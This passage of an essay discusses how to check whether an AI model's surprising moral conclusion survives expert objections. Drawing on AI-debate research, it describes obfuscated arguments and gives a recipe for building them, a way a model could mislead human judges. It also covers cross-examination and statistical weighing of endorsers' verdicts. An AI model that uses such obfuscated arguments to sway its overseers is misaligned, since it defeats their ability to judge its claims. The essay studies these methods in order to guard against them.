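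The first round also selects people who are easily persuaded. Suppose 20 experts on a panel of 100 tend to agree with whatever they have just read. All 20 endorse (3), along with 20 others who have thought it through and won't change their minds without a good reason. Any fluent objection, even a mistaken one, will then produce a reversal rate of 50%. The group that reads weak objections is the best protection against this error, because its easily persuaded members will reverse too.

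### Objections that nobody can check

Even a careful philosopher with plenty of time may be unable to refute some objections. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when they had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, the debater defending the wrong answer could often build a many-step argument with a fatal error somewhere in it. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

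Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, an enormous number from cryptography. Well-known tests show that it is the product of smaller prime numbers, but finding those primes is far beyond anyone's computers. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.
3. So it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that (1) or (2) must be false but can't reliably say which, since that would amount to finding the factors. They can only tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the judge sees one debater defend a complicated argument and the other dispute it, and nearly every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could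 explain that factoring is much harder than testing. They found it harder to tell the two kinds of argument apart in their physics debates.

They also give a recipe for writing such arguments. The arguer chooses a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The claim must also be one that would support the answer and that an honest person might plausibly make. The arguer asserts it, then repeats the process. After enough rounds, the arguer has either a true answer or a stock of plausible falsehoods with which to defend a false one.

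In the moral test, the model's argument for (3) is only three lines long, and the objection may be the obfuscated argument. Here is a short example that a second model might write.

1. If the rifleman owes a walker money, she has a claim to it.
2. Anyone who has a claim can give it up.
3. Nobody can give up a claim they don't know about.
4. The walker doesn't know about the shot.
5. So she has no claim, and he owes her nothing.

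Each step sounds reasonable, but "can" changes its meaning between steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is plausible if it means that people could give up a claim once they learned of it, but step 3 is about what they can do right now. An endorser who doesn't see this can still notice that something is wrong, because the same argument would imply that if a bank secretly overcharges a customer, it owes her nothing until she finds out.

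A model could spread the same trick over forty steps about rights, knowledge and consent. Suppose an endorser has time to examine eight of them and would recognise the faulty one on sight. They have a 20% chance of finding it. If they were 50% confident at the start that the objection was sound, finding no mistake should raise their confidence only to about 56%. An endorser who has checked eight steps and found no mistake will probably feel much surer than that.

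A second model may do this unintentionally, by continuing to produce plausible steps because the organisers told it to object. The endorser, meanwhile, may be right about (3) for reasons they can't set out. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts can often be justified in being 90% confident without being able to write down an argument a layperson could verify.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) suggests a partial remedy. One debater breaks a problem into smaller questions, and the other estimates how likely each answer is to be correct, without having to find the wrong one. The scheme is mathematical and designed for computational problems, but an endorser can borrow the idea. If an objection has 20 independent steps and each seems 95% likely, the chance that they all hold is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so an endorser who agrees with every step should still think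 the objection probably fails. But if the objection was meant to prove (3) false, a 36% chance of success would leave (3) at most 64% likely, so the endorser can't ignore it.

The organisers could limit objections to, say, ten steps. This would exclude some good objections, since honest arguments are sometimes long, but endorsers can't fairly judge an objection they can't check.

### Four ways of changing one's mind

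Endorsers can change their minds in different ways, and the differences matter when deciding whether the model had an insight. Besides asking endorsers which version of (3) they now accept, the organisers should ask whether (3) is true, false or unclear and whether the model's argument supports it.

An endorser may reject (3) and write, "He doesn't owe them money. If he did, every drunk driver would owe money to half the town." If the drunk driver case is a good objection, then (3) is false, which is why nobody had held it before, and the model had no insight. But an endorser who concludes from the point about apology that (3) is false has gone too far, because that objection only undercuts the argument for (3).

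Another endorser may keep (3) but reject the argument for it: "The step from repair to money doesn't work, but he should pay because people who create danger should pay for it." The conclusion survives, but the model deserves only part of the credit. It drew attention to a claim that may be true, but the endorser supplied the better reason. This result shouldn't make the organisers trust the model's next argument more.

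An endorser may also suspend judgment and say, "I no longer know whether he owes them anything." This is a sensible response to the point about apology for someone who relied entirely on the model's argument. The organisers count it as a reversal, but their report shouldn't describe the endorser as an expert who thinks (3) is false. The model has failed to show that it had an insight, though (3) may still be true.

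Finally, an endorser might narrow (3) to grave risks, arguing that the rifleman should pay because each walker stood a real chance of dying, while a drunk driver owes nothing to the people he passed because the danger to each of them was small. The model's conclusion would then be true in part but overstated, and the critic who thought of the drunk driver would deserve some credit for the improved version. Narrowing (3) answers the drunk driver objection, but the point about apology applies to grave risks too, so the endorser still needs a reason why repair should mean money. The organisers should also search the literature again, because somebody may already have defended the narrower claim, in which case the model found nothing new.

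If 15 of 50 endorsers reverse, it therefore matters a great deal whether 12 of them rejected (3) or narrowed it, because most of those who reversed would think the model was wrong in the first case and nearly right in the second.

### Checking a reversal

The organisers can start by letting someone defend (3). Half the endorsers already read the model's replies in the second round. Experts who kept (3) could write replies too, since they may notice something the model missed. If an endorser returns to (3) because a reply points out that the word "can" changes meaning partway through the objection, the objection was faulty and the endorser was wrong to give up (3).

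Some endorsers may return to the conclusion only because the defender spoke last. To measure this, the organisers could give a few endorsers an empty reply that politely restates the model's argument without answering the objection. If 30% return after a real reply and 25% after an empty one, answering the objection made very little difference.

The critic should also have to answer questions. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to stop debaters from shifting the meaning of their words. They saved a copy of each debater when it made a statement, and the opponent could later question that copy, which had no access to the rest of the debate. The organisers could easily do the same with the second model, asking one copy what "can" means in step 2 and another what it means in step 3, then showing endorsers both answers. Cross-examination catches ambiguity, but Barnes and Christiano found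 that it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Next, other people should look for flaws in any objection that caused many reversals, since the judges who ranked the objections beforehand were comparing them and may not have checked every step. The new readers should receive it mixed with objections that moved nobody, without knowing which is which. The organisers can divide a long objection among the readers. If it has forty steps, for example, twenty readers checking four each would cover every step twice. At least a few readers must also check the whole objection, because someone who sees only one step can't notice a change of meaning between two. They should try the objection on a familiar case, as with the bank. If they find no flaw, the objection and the reversals it caused may well be good.

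Finally, the organisers ask again four weeks later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* cites earlier work in which people who had gone along with others' views usually drifted back within about three days, so reversals due to social pressure should mostly be gone after four weeks. But in the paper's own small study, the chatbot's effect on moral ratings was still present two weeks later, and the effects of political arguments also outlast those of social pressure. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In a follow-up that wasn't preregistered, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the 2026 experiments. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

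A reversal that lasts four weeks is therefore unlikely to be mere politeness, but the objection behind it may still be faulty. Endorsers can also forget a good objection. The organisers should ask them to write down from memory what changed their minds. Someone who still rejects (3) and can explain the drunk driver case deserves more weight than someone who remembers only that there was an objection.

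Endorsers' memory of the model's case for (3) will fade too, and this could look like a delayed effect of the objections. Suppose 30% of the endorsers who read strong objections have dropped (3) by the end of the session, and 38% have four weeks later. If the share in the group without objections rises from 12% to 20% over the same period, the objections don't explain the extra eight points. The organisers can find this out only by asking both groups again on the same day.

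## How far a survival or a reversal should change an observer's mind

Suppose that after four weeks, eight of ten endorsers still say the rifleman owes the walkers money. An observer who took no part in the test has to decide how much more to believe (3). The observer might be an editor considering a paper that relies on (3), or a company deciding whether its AI system may act on it. How much the result should change the observer's confidence depends on how often endorsers keep sound conclusions and how often they keep unsound ones. To estimate either rate, the observer needs to know what would make (3) sound, and philosophers disagree about that.

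### What "sound" means

Moral realists think that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone believes. For them, (3) is sound if it is true, and it could be false even if every philosopher accepted it.

Other philosophers link what is right to what people would accept under good conditions. On an ideal observer theory, an act is right if a fully informed and impartial person would approve of it. Hume and Adam Smith had versions of this idea, and Roderick Firth gave it its best-known modern form. In the method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, you start with the judgments you make when you are calm, well informed and have nothing to gain, look for principles that would account for them, and revise both in light of arguments until they agree.

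People with different views of moral truth can use this method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that some of its advocates are realists who treat the result as evidence of objective truth, while Rawls claimed objectivity only for limited political purposes. Constructivists hold that there are no moral facts beyond what people could work out by reasoning well. If they or ideal observer theorists are right, a survival supports (3) more directly than it does on a realist view, where it is only a sign that (3) is true.

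The main objection to treating a survival or a reversal as evidence is that a set of moral beliefs can fit together perfectly and still be fiction. Richard Brandt complained that nobody had given a reason to think that the moral beliefs people hold confidently are also the credible ones. T. M. Scanlon replies that someone who has examined their judgments and tried out principles that might explain them usually has a better-supported view than someone who hasn't. A realist can add that experts catch some false moral conclusions, as tests with deliberately planted errors can show, and that it would be odd if they could catch only planted errors.

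Another problem with tying soundness to acceptance is that people can accept terrible things after careful reflection. Someone with an unshakeable conviction that killing at random is a duty could bring all their other beliefs into line with it. Two careful philosophers might also reach opposite verdicts on (3), which would then seem sound for one and unsound for the other. Scanlon answers that a person can search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in the result. An observer should therefore find where the two philosophers' reasoning diverged. If one kept (3) without noticing that "repair" has two meanings, the other's verdict deserves more weight. If neither made a mistake, Scanlon thinks both views may be equally justified, and an observer who agrees with him should be ready to find that (3) has no single status.

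Ten endorsers reading four objections fall far short of good conditions. Rawls's ideal was to consider every principle that might fit one's judgments and all the relevant arguments, and he doubted that anyone could do this. So even a constructivist should treat survival as evidence about what people would accept on fuller reflection, and needs some way to weigh that evidence.

### The formula

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for weighing a result:

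posterior odds = prior odds × P(result | sound) / P(result | unsound).

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The prior odds are the observer's odds on (3) before seeing the second-round result, and the posterior odds are what they should be afterwards. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If the result is more common for sound conclusions than for unsound ones, the ratio is above 1 and the observer's confidence should rise.

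Suppose an observer gives (3) a 30% chance of being sound, and an endorser keeps a sound conclusion 85% of the time. These numbers, and the two survival rates for unsound conclusions in the table, are invented.

| | Unsound conclusions survive 60% of the time | Unsound conclusions survive 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a survival | 0.85 / 0.60 = 1.42 | 0.85 / 0.25 = 3.4 |
| Chance that (3) is sound after a survival | 38% | 59% |
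| Likelihood ratio of a reversal | 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375 | 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2 |
| Chance that (3) is sound after a reversal | 14% | 8% |

The first column is easier to follow as counts. Suppose there are 200 conclusions like (3), 60 sound and 140 unsound, and each is shown to one endorser. Of these, 51 sound ones and 84 unsound ones survive, so 51 of the 135 survivors, or 38%, are sound. Endorsers give up the other 65, of which 9, or 14%, are sound.

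A survival therefore means little if endorsers usually keep whatever they have accepted, and the experiments on moral persuasion suggest they usually do. A reversal is more informative in the first column because it is rarer.

Observers can agree on the likelihood ratio and still disagree about (3). With a ratio of 3.4, someone who began at 5% should rise to 15%, and someone who began at 60% should rise to 84%. The organisers should publish the ratio and let readers apply it to their own priors. Those priors should already take account of the first round, since a conclusion that some experts have endorsed is probably more likely to be right than a random output of the model. Because the priors already reflect endorsement, both survival rates have to come from endorsed conclusions.

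### Estimating the two rates

Organisers can use seeded arguments to estimate how often unsound conclusions survive. Suppose they put 20 of them through the procedure, each with a different endorser, and 12 endorsers keep the false conclusion. The estimate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. A survival should raise the observer's confidence in (3) from 30% to about 48% if the true rate is 39%, but only to about 32% if it is 78%. Testing fifty endorsers on a single seeded argument would not solve this, because it would measure only how often people keep that one conclusion, which may be unusually tempting.

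The estimate is probably also too low. Somebody had to think of each planted flaw, so critics have a fair chance of finding it. A model's own mistakes may be stranger and harder to find. The endorsers will probably also think of the reasons that make the organisers confident a seeded conclusion is false.

The survival rate for sound conclusions is harder to estimate, because the organisers would need conclusions that are surprising, new to the endorsers and certainly true. Other subjects have plenty of them. In the Monty Hall problem, a game show contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens a losing door from the other two. The contestant then doubles their chances by switching to the remaining door. Most people find this absurd at first, but anyone can confirm it by playing the game a few hundred times. In ethics, the claims everyone is sure of,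 such as that torturing people for fun is wrong, surprise nobody. Some moral conclusions that once seemed shocking are now widely accepted, but they would not be new to the endorsers.

The organisers could use theorems in ethics, such as proofs that several attractive principles can't all be true. Such a result is certain and can be very surprising. But it doesn't establish what anyone should do, and checking a proof is much easier for an endorser than deciding whether an apology is enough.

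The 85% survival rate for sound conclusions will probably remain a guess, so the observer should also work out the update with a lower figure. Suppose sound conclusions survive only half the time, perhaps because a model writes very persuasive bad objections, and unsound ones survive 25% of the time. A survival should then take the observer from 30% to 46% instead of 59%, and a reversal should take them down to 22% instead of 8%.

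### Why ten endorsers are not ten tests

With the rates from the first column, the ratio for eight survivals and two reversals is

1.42⁸ × 0.375² ≈ 2.3,

which would raise the observer's confidence from 30% to about 49%. Seven survivals and three reversals would give a ratio of about 0.6 and lower it to 21%, even though most of the endorsers kept (3). If endorsers keep 85% of sound conclusions and 60% of unsound ones, seven out of ten looks more like an unsound one.

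Multiplying the ratios assumes that the endorsers' answers are independent once we know whether (3) is sound. They won't be, because all ten read the same argument and the same objections, and many of them studied the same books. If the critic explained the point about apology badly, all ten got the bad explanation. If (3) appeals to a misleading intuition that philosophers share, it will mislead most of them.

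Survey researchers have a rule of thumb for this. If any two answers have a correlation of *r*, then *n* answers carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With ten answers and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8. Shrinking the evidence in the same proportion turns the ratio of 2.3 into about 1.16, which takes the observer from 30% to only 33%. More endorsers would hardly help. At this correlation, 200 of them would be worth about two independent ones, and no number would be worth more than two.

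The shortcut is crude and may even get the direction wrong. Statisticians often describe clustered answers with a beta-binomial model, in which each conclusion has its own survival rate and these rates vary around an average. With the same averages and a correlation of 0.5, all ten endorsers would keep a sound conclusion 63% of the time. A split of eight to two is then slightly less likely for a sound conclusion than for an unsound one, with a ratio of about 0.7. Ten survivals out of ten would still favour (3), but they would raise the observer's confidence only to 51%, compared with 93% if answers were independent.

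Nobody knows the real correlation for philosophers judging new moral conclusions. The organisers could estimate it by testing several conclusions, including seeded ones, with ten endorsers each. If each conclusion either keeps nearly all its endorsers or loses nearly all of them, the correlation is high.

They can also try to lower it by giving different endorsers different objections to (3), written by different critics, and by having two people write up the argument separately. Recruiting a few endorsers from contract law or a non-Western tradition should help too. Five varied endorsers might well be worth more than fifty who trained in the same handful of departments.

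### Objections nobody has thought of

Endorsers can only consider objections that somebody has found. An objection to (3) might depend on a distinction that no philosopher has drawn yet, or occur only to someone the organisers didn't ask. It could also take years to work out, or need more than the ten steps that the organisers allow. When an announcement says that (3) survived the strongest available objections, it means the strongest that a few critics and a model produced in the weeks before the second round, whereas critics have had centuries to attack the familiar doctrines of ethics.

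The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne thinks that this sort of gap should worry everyone who holds philosophical beliefs. In *Counterfactual Philosophers* (2014), he argues that people can have reason to give up such beliefs when they think about the philosophers who could have been working but aren't. Applied to (3), his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is partly an accident who becomes a philosopher. Some people who would have been good at it chose other careers, and some philosophers died young.
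2. If a group of these people, with methods like ours, had examined the best argument for (3), they would very likely have found a reason to give it up.
3. So the endorsers should take seriously the possibility that their belief in (3) isn't rational.

Pigliucci (2012), in *Is there a problem of counterfactual philosophers?*, reports a talk in which Ballantyne answered several objections. Ballantyne doubted that imaginary philosophers who shared our methods would have to agree with us, and the panel's split over (3) supports him. He also rejected the idea that imaginary critics and defenders cancel out, because a person who expects good arguments on both sides should be unsure, and so much less confident than before. Pigliucci asked "so what?", since philosophers who don't exist can't tell us their objections and we can only answer real critics. He agreed, though, that it is good to remember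 that there may be a decisive objection we haven't found.

Using a second model weakens Pigliucci's reply a little, because the organisers can prompt it for objections a thousand times and so reach some critics who would otherwise never have existed. But all these critics would share the model's blind spots.

Fantl (2020) offers a better reply in a review of Ballantyne's *Knowing Our Limits*. People can reasonably reject the argument that nobody can cross a room, even if they can't find its flaw. Fantl thinks many controversial beliefs have enough support to withstand objections in the same way, including objections nobody has made. The claim that the rifleman owes money lacks that kind of support. It rests only on the model's argument and perhaps an endorser's feeling that the rifleman shouldn't get his fun for free.

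The philosopher Kyle Stanford makes a related argument from the history of science. According to Votsis's review of his book, Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that the evidence of the time supported about as well as their own theories. Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"*, a philosophy seminar handout, quotes the physicist Pierre Duhem's version of the worry: "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" Stanford criticises eliminative inference, in which someone rules out all the rivals to a theory and concludes that the theory is right. Such an inference is reliable only if the most plausible rivals were among those considered.

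An observer who believes (3) because every objection failed is making the same kind of inference. In philosophy, too, strong objections have come late. Many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief until 1963, when Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper of counterexamples that anyone could have thought of. Surprises may be more common in philosophy than in physics because, as Pigliucci points out, data rule out fewer positions in philosophy.

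In *What you don't know can't hurt you*, Chakravartty (2007) defends scientific realism against Stanford's pessimism about science. Chakravartty says Stanford's argument combines an old problem, that data can fit more than one theory, with a historical argument similar to the one that cites past theories that turned out to be false. A scientific realist can at least point to theories that have made successful predictions for a century, while a defender of (3) has no comparable record.

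### Adding the missing objections to the sum

The observer can allow for missing objections without knowing what they are. Endorsers may keep an unsound conclusion because they resisted a good objection, or because nobody gave them one. Suppose that critics find the flaw in an unsound conclusion 70% of the time, and that 25% of endorsers keep the conclusion anyway. In the other 30% of cases, endorsers see only objections that miss, and they keep the conclusion 85% of the time, as they would a sound one. The overall survival rate for unsound conclusions is then

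0.70 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.43.

A survival has a likelihood ratio of about 2, which raises the observer's confidence in the conclusion from 30% to 46%. If critics found every flaw, it would rise to 59%. If they found none, it should stay at 30% however many endorsers kept the conclusion (3). Better endorsers can only partly make up for critics who miss flaws. Even if everyone who saw the flaw gave up the conclusion at once, confidence would rise only to 59% if critics missed three flaws in ten.

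A method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake could help estimate how many objections the critics miss. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The organisers can do the same with objections if the human critics write theirs before seeing the second model's list. Suppose the humans find 12 serious objections and the model finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The model found half of the humans' objections, so its 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be 20. The two lists contain 16 different objections, leaving about four that nobody has found. This is likely to be an underestimate, since some objections are easy for everybody to find and others are hard for everybody, and the method can't count objections that neither people nor current models could think of.

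### What further rounds add

More rounds give critics more chances to find a flaw. Suppose the organisers hold a round each year, with new objections and one new endorser, and the critics always miss the same three in ten flaws. The other invented figures stay the same.

| Rounds survived | Chance that (3) is sound |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| One | 46% |
| Two | 54% |
| Three | 57% |
| Any number | Never more than 59% |

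Each survival should raise an observer's confidence less than the one before, because the remaining unsound conclusions are increasingly those whose flaws this kind of critic can't find. A fourth round like the others would add about one percentage point. If the organisers instead brought in critics who could find half of the flaws the earlier ones missed, a fourth survival would raise the figure to about 68%. Money is better spent on a different kind of critic, such as a specialist in another legal tradition or a much more capable model, than on repeating the same search.

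Whether the ceiling on an observer's confidence can be removed depends on what "sound" means. A realist has to allow for flaws that no amount of reflection would reveal, so even the best critics could not remove it. A constructivist can say that if nobody could find a flaw, even after considering every argument there is, then it isn't a flaw, so the ceiling comes only from the limits of the critics the organisers hired.

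Testing again later also helps in ways that new objections alone don't. Other philosophers, probably including some who would never have joined a panel, will have published replies to (3) by then, and the novelty of the argument will have worn off. The organisers should put a date on each result, as in "survived the objections available in October 2026", so that nobody mistakes an old survival for a current one.

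But later answers aren't automatically better. An endorser might keep (3) in October and drop it in March because the fashion in their department has changed. The encyclopedia mentions a similar objection to reflective equilibrium, that the standard drifts as people change their minds. A later verdict deserves more weight if the endorser can name an argument they hadn't considered before.

### When survival earns credit

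The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo holds in *Severe Testing* (2025) that data are evidence for a claim only to the extent that the claim has passed a test that probably would have found it flawed if, and only if, it is flawed. The claim must fit the data, and it must be highly probable that the claim would not have passed so well if it were false. She calls that probability the severity of the test.

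In the table of likelihood ratios, a single endorser's survival has a severity of 40% in the first column and 75% in the second, since those are the chances that the endorser would have reversed if (3) were unsound. Sincere effort by the critics doesn't raise the severity. Even if they spend months trying to refute (3), the test was not severe if endorsers keep most of the seeded conclusions that the same critics attack.

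Severity measures how well a claim has been tested, not how probable it is. In the first column, with independent answers, at least eight of ten endorsers would keep an unsound conclusion about one time in six. An eight-to-two split therefore has a severity of 83%, but an observer who started 30% confident in (3) should end up only about 49% confident. If answers cluster as in the beta-binomial model, at least eight endorsers would keep an unsound conclusion 45% of the time, so the severity falls to about 55%.

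Mayo also argues that likelihood ratios can make a poorly tested claim look well supported, because a ratio compares the claim with only one rival. If someone compares "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black", a single white swan refutes the second claim and makes the ratio infinite, but hardly tests whether the figure is 90% rather than 50%. The same could happen with (3). Suppose endorsers would keep (3) 20% of the time if the rifleman owed nothing and 70% of the time if he owed only an apology. The ratio for a survival is 0.85 / 0.20, or about 4.3, against the first rival, but only 1.2 against the second. If the apology is four times as likely as the other rival, the overall survival rate for unsound conclusions is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.42. The organisers should therefore count every alternative to (3) as part of "unsound", including the ones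 they find hardest to exclude.

She also worries about selective reporting. Suppose the organisers run the second round with three endorsers and report only one who kept (3). If unsound conclusions survive 25% of the time, at least one of three independent endorsers would keep an unsound conclusion 58% of the time. The observer should then be about 42% confident, but will be 59% confident if they think there was only one endorser. The statisticians and philosophers whom Mayo criticises accept that a likelihood ratio ignores the sampling plan, such as when the researchers decided to stop. They can rightly reply that an observer who knows about all three endorsers can put all three answers into the formula, but this helps only if the organisers disclose those answers, along with any other conclusions they tested and dropped. The simplest safeguard is to announce the number of endorsers, rounds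 and conclusions in advance.

Mayo's standard applies to specific flaws as well as to whole claims, so surviving an objection can support a claim on one point and not on another. When endorsers keep (3) after reading that surgeons would owe their patients money, the observer gains almost no evidence for it, since the endorsers would probably have kept it even if it were false. The drunk driver case is a harder test of whether (3) applies too widely. If an endorser can explain why the driver really should pay everyone he swerved past, the observer has some reason to think that (3) does not apply too widely, but learns nothing about whether repair has to mean money.
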